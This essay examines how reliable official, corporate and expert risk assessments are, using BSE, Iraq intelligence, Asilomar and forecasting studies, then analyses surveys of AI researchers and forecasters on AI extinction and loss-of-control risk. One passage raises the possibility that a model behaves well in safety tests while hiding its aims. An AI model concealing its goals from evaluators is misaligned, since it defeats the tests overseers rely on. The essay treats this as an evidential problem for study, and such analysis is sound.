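Governments have both understated and overstated risks. In the late 1980s British cattle began dying of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, and ministers had to say whether people could catch it from beef. The Independent's *How one cow's death led to an epidemic* gives the sequence of events. The chief medical officer said in 1990 that beef was safe to eat, and his successor repeated this in 1993, around the time annual cases in cattle peaked at 36,771. In 1995 Stephen Churchill, aged 19, became the first person known to have died of variant CJD, the human form of the disease. The next year the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that exposure to BSE was the best explanation for such cases. BBC News' *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000) reported that Dorrell later regretted having said there was "no conceivable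 risk from beef".

An inquiry into BSE, or mad cow disease, led by the judge Lord Phillips, heard 338 witnesses and reported in October 2000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*, the inquiry found that the government had not deliberately lied but had followed a policy of "sedation" to prevent panic and protect beef exports. Officials sincerely thought the risk to people was remote, partly because scientists believed BSE had come from scrapie, a sheep disease that had never spread to humans. The inquiry concluded that BSE had probably begun as a mutation in cattle in the 1970s, in which case scrapie's long safety record was little evidence that BSE was safe for people.

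The officials therefore misjudged the danger first, then made things worse by passing on their conclusion without the doubts. They did not explain the possible danger even to some of the people enforcing the rules that kept suspect offal out of food, who might have been stricter if they had known what the rules were for. The government banned parts of the cow from food while calling beef safe, so it evidently gave the danger some weight. A government's precautions can be better evidence of its beliefs than its announcements.

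Variant CJD has killed fewer than 200 people in Britain, far below the worst forecasts scientists made after 1996. The risk to any one person who ate beef was arguably "remote", but the claim of "no conceivable risk" was wrong from the start, because scientists had already considered that risk.

Official reassurance is harder to assess for AI than it was for BSE. Ministers dealing with BSE could draw on an established science of animal disease, although the advice they got was misleading. No older technology has a safety record that is as close a precedent for advanced AI as scrapie seemed to be for BSE.

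### Iraq's missing weapons

The US intelligence agencies overestimated the threat from Iraq in October 2002, when they judged in a joint estimate that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical ones. After the invasion of 2003, investigators found no such stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission with full access to the agencies' documents, traces the errors.

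Intelligence analysts reasonably suspected that Iraq was hiding weapons programmes, because Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, hidden earlier programmes and obstructed inspectors. Over time they came to presume this, and began to treat evidence against it as evidence of concealment. For example, most agencies thought the high-strength aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for enriching uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but when Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story.

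If an analyst would count both a confession and a denial as support for a theory, neither is a strong test of it. Some arguments about AI have the same weakness. A researcher might take bad behaviour in a safety test as a sign of danger, and good behaviour as a sign that the model is hiding its aims. The researcher then needs another test that could give evidence against the model being dangerous.

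Almost everything the agencies believed about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The WMD Commission noted that repeated items in the president's daily briefing seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from the same source. This is Goldman's problem of the guru and his followers, except that the briefing's readers did not know the items shared a source. People inside the agencies learned of doubts about Curveball before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the United Nations, but nobody told him.

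The commission found no evidence that the agencies told the president what he wanted to hear, and analysts uniformly denied that political pressure had changed their judgments. Their denials are not conclusive, since few analysts would admit that it had, and motivated reasoning can work without anyone noticing it. But the agencies also had an innocent reason to overestimate Iraq's weapons programs. They had underestimated them before and became too suspicious as a result. In November 1990 they had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, and after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer than almost anyone expected.

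According to The Vindicator's *INTELLIGENCE Report*, President George W. Bush and other senior officials sometimes publicly overstated what the intelligence showed, although the estimate included the caveat that "we lack specific information on many key aspects" of Iraq's programmes. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, reports that a Senate committee found the estimate's main judgments were also either overstated or unsupported by the underlying reporting. Certainty seems to have grown from the raw reports to the estimate, and again from the estimate to the speeches. A politician's summary of secret evidence about AI could become overstated in the same way, in whichever direction the politician favours.

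### Intelligence forecasts that nobody chose for their fame

One disastrous estimate is weak evidence of how accurate intelligence analysts normally are. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined routine forecasts from a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. Between 2005 and 2011, the unit's 15 analysts gave numerical probabilities for their forecasts in the internal versions of their reports. A typical forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Outside experts then judged whether the forecast events had happened.

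Of 1,514 forecasts with clear outcomes, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. But the analysts were too cautious. To make the probabilities match the outcomes, Mandel and Barnes had to move a forecast of 75% up to 90%, and one of 25% down to 10%. The analysts were more cautious on questions that mattered more to policymakers. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, looked at 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely" instead of numbers, and again found good calibration but too little confidence.

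Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts did well because they had to defend each judgment to managers and other sceptical readers, and knew that errors would have serious consequences. They also wrote for officials, not voters, so they had little reason to reassure or alarm anyone. If that is right, a confidential government assessment of AI could be much better than the same government's public statements.

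The study is a limited guide to AI. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to score. The rest mostly resolved within about a year and concerned elections, wars and alliances, which have many precedents. The analysts also chose their own questions, so they could have avoided the ones they found hardest.

A reader also cannot adjust every agency's forecasts in the same direction, because the Canadian unit's forecasts were too cautious and the Iraq estimate was too confident. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations to study their own record before copying the correction, but few have such a record. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that the standards agencies teach their analysts are largely untested and may even make the analysts' judgments worse.

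### Scientists judging their own technology

Scientists who build something often know more about it than the companies and governments that pay for it, and sometimes have less reason to mislead, but they have still been wrong about its future. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon afterwards thought of a way to do it. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, each of those could split another atom, and the reaction would sustain itself. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British navy to keep it secret. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in 1938, and a team in Chicago that included Szilard ran the first nuclear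 reactor in December 1942.

Rutherford was right that the methods he knew used far more energy than they released, but he wrongly extended that judgment to methods nobody had found. Some historians think he was less dismissive in private, but his remark is usually taken as sincere, and he had no product to protect. His error was therefore a failure of competence, even though he had perhaps the best credentials in the world.

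Szilard's case was weaker at the time than the story suggests. He knew of no element that would sustain a chain reaction, and spent years looking at the wrong ones. A careful outsider in 1933 would have had to weigh a great experimentalist's view against an unproven idea, and most unproven ideas fail. The episode supports giving some probability to a danger that leading experts dismiss, but not siding with the dissenter every time.

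Researchers can also be too hopeful about work they are running. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, trial leaders gave their own trials a 60% chance on average of achieving the main result, and 43% did. They gave a 72% chance of finishing on time, and 13% did. Their forecasts of the main result scored no better than answering 50% every time. They were forecasting success rather than danger, but an AI developer's estimate that a safety method will work in time is a similar forecast.

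Molecular biologists made the opposite error in the 1970s, when they learned to move genes from one organism to another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, or genes for antibiotic resistance, might escape and infect people. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments. About 140 researchers met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. For some experiments, the safeguards included using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

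The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued strict rules for recombinant DNA research in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as evidence grew that the hazards were smaller than researchers had feared. Nobody has traced an outbreak to the experiments that worried those researchers. The early safeguards may have prevented some accidents, but they can't explain why so little went wrong after the NIH relaxed the rules.

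The 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA research, is the closest precedent for AI researchers who warn about their own work. The biologists gave up experiments they wanted to do, which suggests that they were sincere, although they also hoped to show that scientists could regulate themselves before politicians stepped in. They were honest and knew the field well, but on the whole they were too worried about the risks.

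Their warning was modest, however. Most said they did not know how large the risk was, and the absence of a disaster does not refute a small probability of one. They also left biological weapons off the agenda, while the Soviet Union was starting to use genetic engineering in a secret weapons programme. Insiders who study accidents closely may overestimate them and still miss the danger from people who intend harm.

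### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Historians write about Exxon, tobacco, BSE and Iraq because the statements made in those cases turned out to be false. A list of such scandals is subject to a selection effect, because it leaves out reassurances that were correct. When a company reassures the public and is right, nobody sues, no court opens its files and few people remember. For example, before CERN, the European physics laboratory, switched on its largest particle collider in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. CERN's physicists, who had a strong interest in running the collider, said it was safe, and they were right.

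Suppose there are 100 new products, of which 10 are dangerous, and that their makers speak as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Maker's statement | Dangerous products | Safe products | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is safe" | 9 | 88 | 9% |
| "It may be dangerous" | 1 | 2 | 33% |

Lawsuits expose the nine false reassurances, and historians write nine books about them. A maker's reassurance is still a very weak sign of safety, because it lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 9%. A reader of the books might take it as a sign of danger, because the books show only that makers of dangerous products usually offer reassurance, not how often makers of safe products do.

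The objection therefore defeats the claim that industries and governments are usually wrong about risk, but not the narrower claim that an AI company's assurance of safety should count for very little unless it comes with evidence that others can check. Tobacco and oil companies gave similar assurances when the danger was real.

The objection applies much less to the review of sponsored trials and the Canadian study, because the researchers set rules for what to include before they knew how each case would come out. The faults they found were also milder than those in the scandals. The review found a tilt of about a quarter in favour of the sponsor, and the Canadian study found forecasts that were slightly too cautious. A forecaster should start from figures like these when deciding how far to discount an ordinary source with a stake in the question, and keep the scandals in mind as examples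 of how much worse the bias can be.

Insiders in older industries rarely warned of danger, so their warnings are harder to judge from history. In the table, a warning more than triples the estimated chance that a product is dangerous, but only because makers of safe products almost never give one. If six more of the 90 safe products had come with a warning, the share of warnings that were true would fall from 33% to 11%, barely above the reader's starting estimate. Asilomar is one warning that mostly did not come true, but a single case cannot establish how often insiders give false alarms. Older industries therefore offer almost no evidence of how often an AI company would give one.

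## What surveys of AI researchers show

Public warnings and denials come from people who chose to speak, and journalists choose which statements to repeat. A survey can reduce this selection effect by asking everyone in a field the same question, including people who would never sign an open letter and have no AI product to sell. The longest-running survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

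### Whom AI Impacts asked, and what they answered

AI Impacts selects experts by recent publication at leading AI venues rather than by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in a preprint that they collected about 21,800 names and found 18,459 working email addresses. They offered each person $50, because a pilot had shown that payment increased replies, and sent several reminders. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. Replies came from 2,778 people, or 15%. The 2022 round had 738 respondents and a response rate of about 17%.

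In every round, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 2016 figures below on good and bad outcomes come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The other figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the journal version of the 2023 paper.

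| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share wanting society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The 5% estimate did not change, even though respondents came to expect human-level machines 13 years earlier. A researcher who based the estimate on how much time is left to make AI safe would presumably have raised it. For many respondents, 5% may mean "unlikely, but not negligible".

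Other measures show no clear trend either, and someone could cite them selectively to claim that researchers had become less worried or that they had not. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' mean estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. But on a separate question about human extinction, the mean estimate rose from 15.7% to 16.2%.

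*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' paper on the 2024 round, sums up respondents' view of advanced AI in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". These answers are two years old, and the detailed figures below, from October 2023, are three years old. Both predate the break-ins and resignations of 2026.

### How one question gives both 5% and 16.2%

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so newspapers could truthfully have reported either figure as what AI researchers think.

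The gap between the mean and the median arises because a few answers are much higher than the rest. Ten invented answers reproduce it: 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The median, or middle value, is 5%. The answers add up to 162, so the mean is 16.2%, and the three highest answers make up 140 of the 162. If the highest answer were 20% instead of 80%, the mean would drop to 10.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

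The answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and the middle 90% of them from 0% to 70%. The median describes a researcher in the middle of the field and doesn't depend on how high the highest answers are. The mean does depend on them, but a fairly small minority can move it a long way. Neither figure describes a consensus, because there isn't one. Grace and her colleagues point out that researchers who disagree this much can't all be close to the truth.

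### How wording moves the answers

AI Impacts randomly assigned other respondents slightly different versions of the extinction question. Nearly all respondents also answered the question with five outcomes, so they were asked about the subject twice.

| Wording in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" as one of five outcomes of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
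| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Some of these differences make sense. A catastrophe within 100 years is less likely than a catastrophe at any time, and respondents gave it a slightly lower probability. But losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet respondents put its probability about three percentage points higher on average. With groups of this size, chance would rarely produce such a gap. Naming a particular route to disaster probably made it easier to imagine.

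The first row is also odd, because its mean is the lowest of the four when two things should make it higher. The estimate is conditional on human-level machines existing, and "extremely bad" could include outcomes milder than extinction. People may give a bad outcome a lower probability when it is listed beside four others, because the list reminds them how many other ways things could go.

The 10% threshold makes these shifts look larger. People like round numbers, so many answer exactly 5% or 10%, and a slight change of mood moves a large group across the threshold. "Between 38% and 51%" is an honest way to report the result. A headline that quotes only "half of researchers" is based on the wording that produced the highest figure.

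Framing affects answers about timing much more. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo humans at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Some respondents were asked when the probability of human-level machines would reach a given level, and others were asked for the probability by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34.

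Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the extinction questions. One form of this objection is that asking about extinction suggests the idea to respondents. AI Impacts can partly answer this with its own data, because half of the respondents got questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. The different wordings of the extinction question produced medians of 5% or 10%. Framing therefore changes the answers by a factor of about two, which is too much for anyone who needs a precise figure, but the risk remains a concern even at 5%.

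Anchoring, in which a number people have just seen influences their estimates, is a more serious worry. Grace and her colleagues cite an experiment, reported by Karger and colleagues in 2023, in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who simply gave a percentage.

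In *FAQ*, AI Impacts' October 2025 reply to critics, Grace gives several reasons to think that AI researchers are not making the same mistake. Someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10%, 20% or more, and it's hard to believe that they all meant a tiny fraction of a percent. People who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably come across other small probabilities, give similar or slightly higher figures. Only one experiment has found so large an effect.

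These are good reasons to believe that most respondents don't really mean "one in a million", but they don't show that the figure would still be 5% if the question used a different format. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random group of AI researchers the lightning example and the "1 in X" form. Until someone does, the figure should count as what researchers say when asked for a percentage.

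### The 85% who did not reply

If worried researchers were keener to take part, the results exaggerate how common worry is. How much this matters depends on which result is in question. Suppose that people who would give a high answer were *r* times as likely to reply as everyone else. If a share *s* of the respondents gave a high answer, the share in the whole field is

*s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*))

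On the question with five outcomes, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least a 10% chance.

| How much likelier worried researchers were to reply | Share of the field giving 5% or more | Share of the field giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 58% | 38% |
| 1.4 times | 50% | 30% |
| 2 times | 41% | 23% |
| 5 times | 22% | 11% |

If worried researchers were 1.4 times as likely to answer as others, which would be a fairly mild bias, the true median would be below 5%. But even if they were five times as likely to answer, which would be extraordinary, one researcher in nine would still give a 10% chance or more to something as bad as extinction. Response bias could therefore easily change the median, but not the finding that many researchers are worried.

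Grace argues that the bias is small. When deciding whether to open the survey, most people could not have known that it would ask about extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Among people who answered anything, 95% reached the end, so hardly anyone quit because of what the survey asked. In 2022 she sent invitations under different names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its alarm about AI, and saw no systematic difference in who replied. She calls this an informal trial because she was changing other things at the same time.

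She accepts that AI safety specialists were probably more likely to respond, but they can't have been numerous, since only about 10% of respondents called the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" still gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. These respondents are unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey because they were worried about that danger.

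Some bias surely remains. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate biases the results in the opposite direction. When AI Impacts asked people in 2024 why they were declining, only 12 responded, and two mentioned disliking what such surveys lead to. On balance, Grace's argument against a large bias is convincing, but it can't rule out a bias by a factor of 1.4, as it would have to do to support the claim that the median is "at least 5%".

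### Organisers with a view of their own

Scientific American also connected the survey with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with its resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. The argument is that if AI Impacts' funders want to hear that AI is dangerous, AI Impacts has a reason to find that researchers agree.

Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little need to please anyone. Much of the money raised for the survey went to respondents, to bring in people who would otherwise have ignored it. She says it would be strange to pay $100,000 to reduce a bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

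Motivated reasoning is a more likely problem with the AI Impacts surveys than fraud, which few critics would allege. The organisers have a view on AI risk, since AI Impacts' website carries a post headed "Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes". People with that view might ask about extinction three times and never about medical cures. But the organisers registered their analysis in advance, published the data and kept almost the same questions from round to round, so their view could more easily have influenced the questions than the answers.

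### Answers given without much thought

People who have hardly considered the matter also say 5%, which answers one objection to the survey but raises another, because it means that much of the headline figure comes from people who have given the question little thought. The respondents are experts in building AI, and their forecasts of its abilities have been wrong before. They have no known skill at predicting what it will do to humanity, and they answered as part of a questionnaire that took about 15 minutes.

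Grace largely concedes this and calls the answers rough estimates, but she defends them on two grounds. First, people had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and even careless guesses are enough to refute that. Second, policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

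The first point is sound because it concerns what researchers believe, which surveys measure. The second is weaker because averaging many guesses cancels out errors that differ from person to person but not errors they share, and researchers who have read the same few arguments may share many errors.

Respondents don't seem to hold their concerns about AI risk firmly. In 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Many of them must also have put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5% or more. The possibility that an advanced AI might do exactly what it was asked, and not what people wanted, was a very important problem or one of the most important in the field according to 54%, but they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

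### Researchers asked in other ways

A team at University College London surveyed more researchers than AI Impacts did and gave a less alarming picture of their views. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) examined whether a public debate "dominated by a few powerful voices" reflected what researchers think. Tech Brew (2025) reported that of 4,260 respondents, surveyed in the summer of 2024, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks. The team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Its article on the replies, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Responsible AI UK), is subtitled "Our survey suggests not".

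The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. A person can expect AI to do far more good than harm and still see a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe.

Asked an open question about their biggest worry, researchers name what comes to mind first, and for most of them that isn't extinction. AI Impacts found the same when it listed 11 possible harms. False information came top, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong ranked seventh for extreme concern. The London team and AI Impacts agree that researchers worry most about misuse and social harm, but disagree about whether a remote danger that people mention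 only when asked should count as a concern. It should count for a forecaster, because people can honestly estimate the probability of a danger that isn't the first they think of.

AI Impacts considers its own survey more reliable because the London team had a response rate of 4%, reported no effort to measure non-response bias, and excluded about a fifth of completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is judging a competitor, but the low response rate is a fact, and it leaves more room for bias in either direction.

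Smaller surveys give varied results. Grace and colleagues list several, including a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues of authors at the same two conferences that AI Impacts had used. Respondents were offered the same kind of choice among five outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. Of the 2,652 people invited, 524 responded, a higher response rate than AI Impacts had in 2023. In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about the eventual outcome of AI, and 17% were pessimistic. The typical researcher's figure could therefore as easily be 2% as 5%, but a sizeable minority took the possibility of catastrophe seriously in every survey that asked about it.

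Opinion about policy may be moving faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 what speed of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Part of this apparent shift may come from the wording, because the 2023 question covered all AI projects and offered no option to stop, though a large shift would not be surprising after the events of 2026. Researchers who want to slow down may also differ widely in their estimates of the risk.

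### People who study the danger for a living

Specialists in AI safety give much higher figures. In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders in the field gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That is five times the median AI Impacts got when it asked researchers in general about the next 100 years.

Safety specialists may give higher estimates because they have thought about the subject longer than anyone else and know the arguments on both sides. But they also chose the work, and somebody who considers AI harmless is unlikely to spend a career making it safe. A survey of specialists would therefore find high estimates whether or not the danger was real. In AI Impacts' data, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave answers similar to the others' or somewhat higher, not five times as high. Their thinking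 may have been shallower than a specialist's, but if reflection alone led people to 25%, the difference would probably be larger. Much of the gap between specialists and other researchers thus probably comes from who enters the field and whom they talk to once there.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a broader panel of 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years if organisations carried on as usual. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest figure, at 21.5%.

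Here "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. A very costly cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify, as would the damage that Dario Amodei fears from a swarm of AI agents. The 21.5% and AI Impacts' 5% are therefore estimates of different outcomes.

Even assuming that companies and governments took sensible precautions, the panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. The risks overlap, so the panel's implied figure is lower, but nobody asked the experts for it directly, and it might have surprised some of them. People tend to give a higher total when they judge a danger in parts than when they judge it as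 a whole. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies. The ranking, which puts dangerous capabilities and competition between developers at the top, is probably more useful than the percentages.

### Asking the machines

On 6 November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk asked a few hundred language models AI Impacts' general extinction question, word for word. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) analyses the answers of 241 models from 33 developers. Kauk asked each model five times at each of its reasoning settings. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause given was loss of control over AI.

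It would be a mistake to count this as 241 more experts, or even as one. Language models are trained on human writing, which probably includes AI Impacts' results and many articles about them. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. If a model trained on a published median of 5% and mean of 16.2% answers 10%, it is passing on what people wrote. Agreement among models therefore gives no new information about the risk, just as followers who repeat Goldman's guru add no support for his views. Kauk makes the same point about models, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

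The difference between expensive and cheap models is harder to explain as models repeating what people have written. The most expensive models, which tend to be the most capable, give a risk of about 13%, compared with about 7% for the cheapest. Kauk raises the possibility that better models have more information about their own capabilities. But a more capable model may also reproduce more of what alarmed people have written, or its developer may have trained it to treat the subject more seriously. Kauk suggests keeping published estimates out of the training data to see whether the answers change. Chatbots could also influence future surveys. If researchers consult one before filling in the next questionnaire, its response will partly repeat their own earlier answers.

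### What a median of 5% can support

AI Impacts found median estimates of the chance of catastrophe of at least 5% among researchers in industry and in academia, among those who had studied in the United States, Europe and Asia, and among those who had barely thought about the question. Seniority made little difference. The median was already 5% in 2016, years before ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023, so recent publicity can't have created the concern. Some critics attribute talk of catastrophe to AI companies' marketing or to the beliefs of a small circle around them. These results are strong evidence that neither explanation is complete, though company heads may still exaggerate for their own reasons.

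Surveys show what AI researchers believe about extinction risk, but how well those beliefs indicate the actual risk depends on the researchers' competence to estimate it. They have never had outcomes against which to check and correct their estimates. It's hard to say why the median answer in 2023 would have been different if the real probability were 0.5%, or 30%.

The reader in the earlier example began with a 10% probability that the risk is "high" (a 20% chance of catastrophe) and a 90% probability that it is "low" (a 1% chance). Suppose researchers would give a median of 5% or more with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low. These numbers are guesses, which assume that researchers have some insight but also tend to name small round figures. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, and the reader's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises from 2.9% to about 3.5%. The survey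 gives no reason to replace that estimate with 5%. It matters much more to someone who had put the risk near zero because they wrongly believed that the people who build AI aren't worried.

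## How forecasters, experts and company leaders have performed

Forecasting tournaments demand more than a 15-minute survey. Participants work on the questions for weeks or months, defend their forecasts to people who disagree, and are scored once the outcomes are known. Company leaders also attach dates to some of their predictions, so by late 2026 their record could be compared with those of forecasters and researchers.

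### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The institute, a nonprofit whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, recruited 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams. Because forecasts reaching to 2100 could not be scored in time to award prizes, the institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

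| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. The experts in the last row are the AI specialists, whose figure is about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

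Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in months of discussion, even though participants could earn money by persuading people. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because nobody would ever embarrass them over a wrong forecast for 2100. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for distant dates and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

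Participants may also have had more innocent reasons for not changing their minds. Someone who knew the other side's arguments before the tournament had already taken them into account, and had no reason to change their forecast on hearing them again. The work was also tiring, and 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. One participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled that feedback usually took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the question.

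The experts were not representative of their fields, and the institute doesn't claim they were. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The briefing material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of them exactly 5%, which may have anchored the answers. People who rated the risk from AI as high also tended to rate the risks from pandemics and nuclear weapons as high. A general tendency to expect disaster would explain this more readily than knowledge of AI would.

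### What the two sides disagree about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked for eight weeks with 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and other people in effective altruism had recommended the concerned experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert spent 31.

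The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

Both groups also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned experts 88%, that by 2100 AI would outdo humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields. They differed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 among the concerned experts and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned experts 40%, that AI would do severe harm over the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population or in human well-being. The sceptics were therefore much less confident about humanity's distant future than their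 0.12% estimate suggests.

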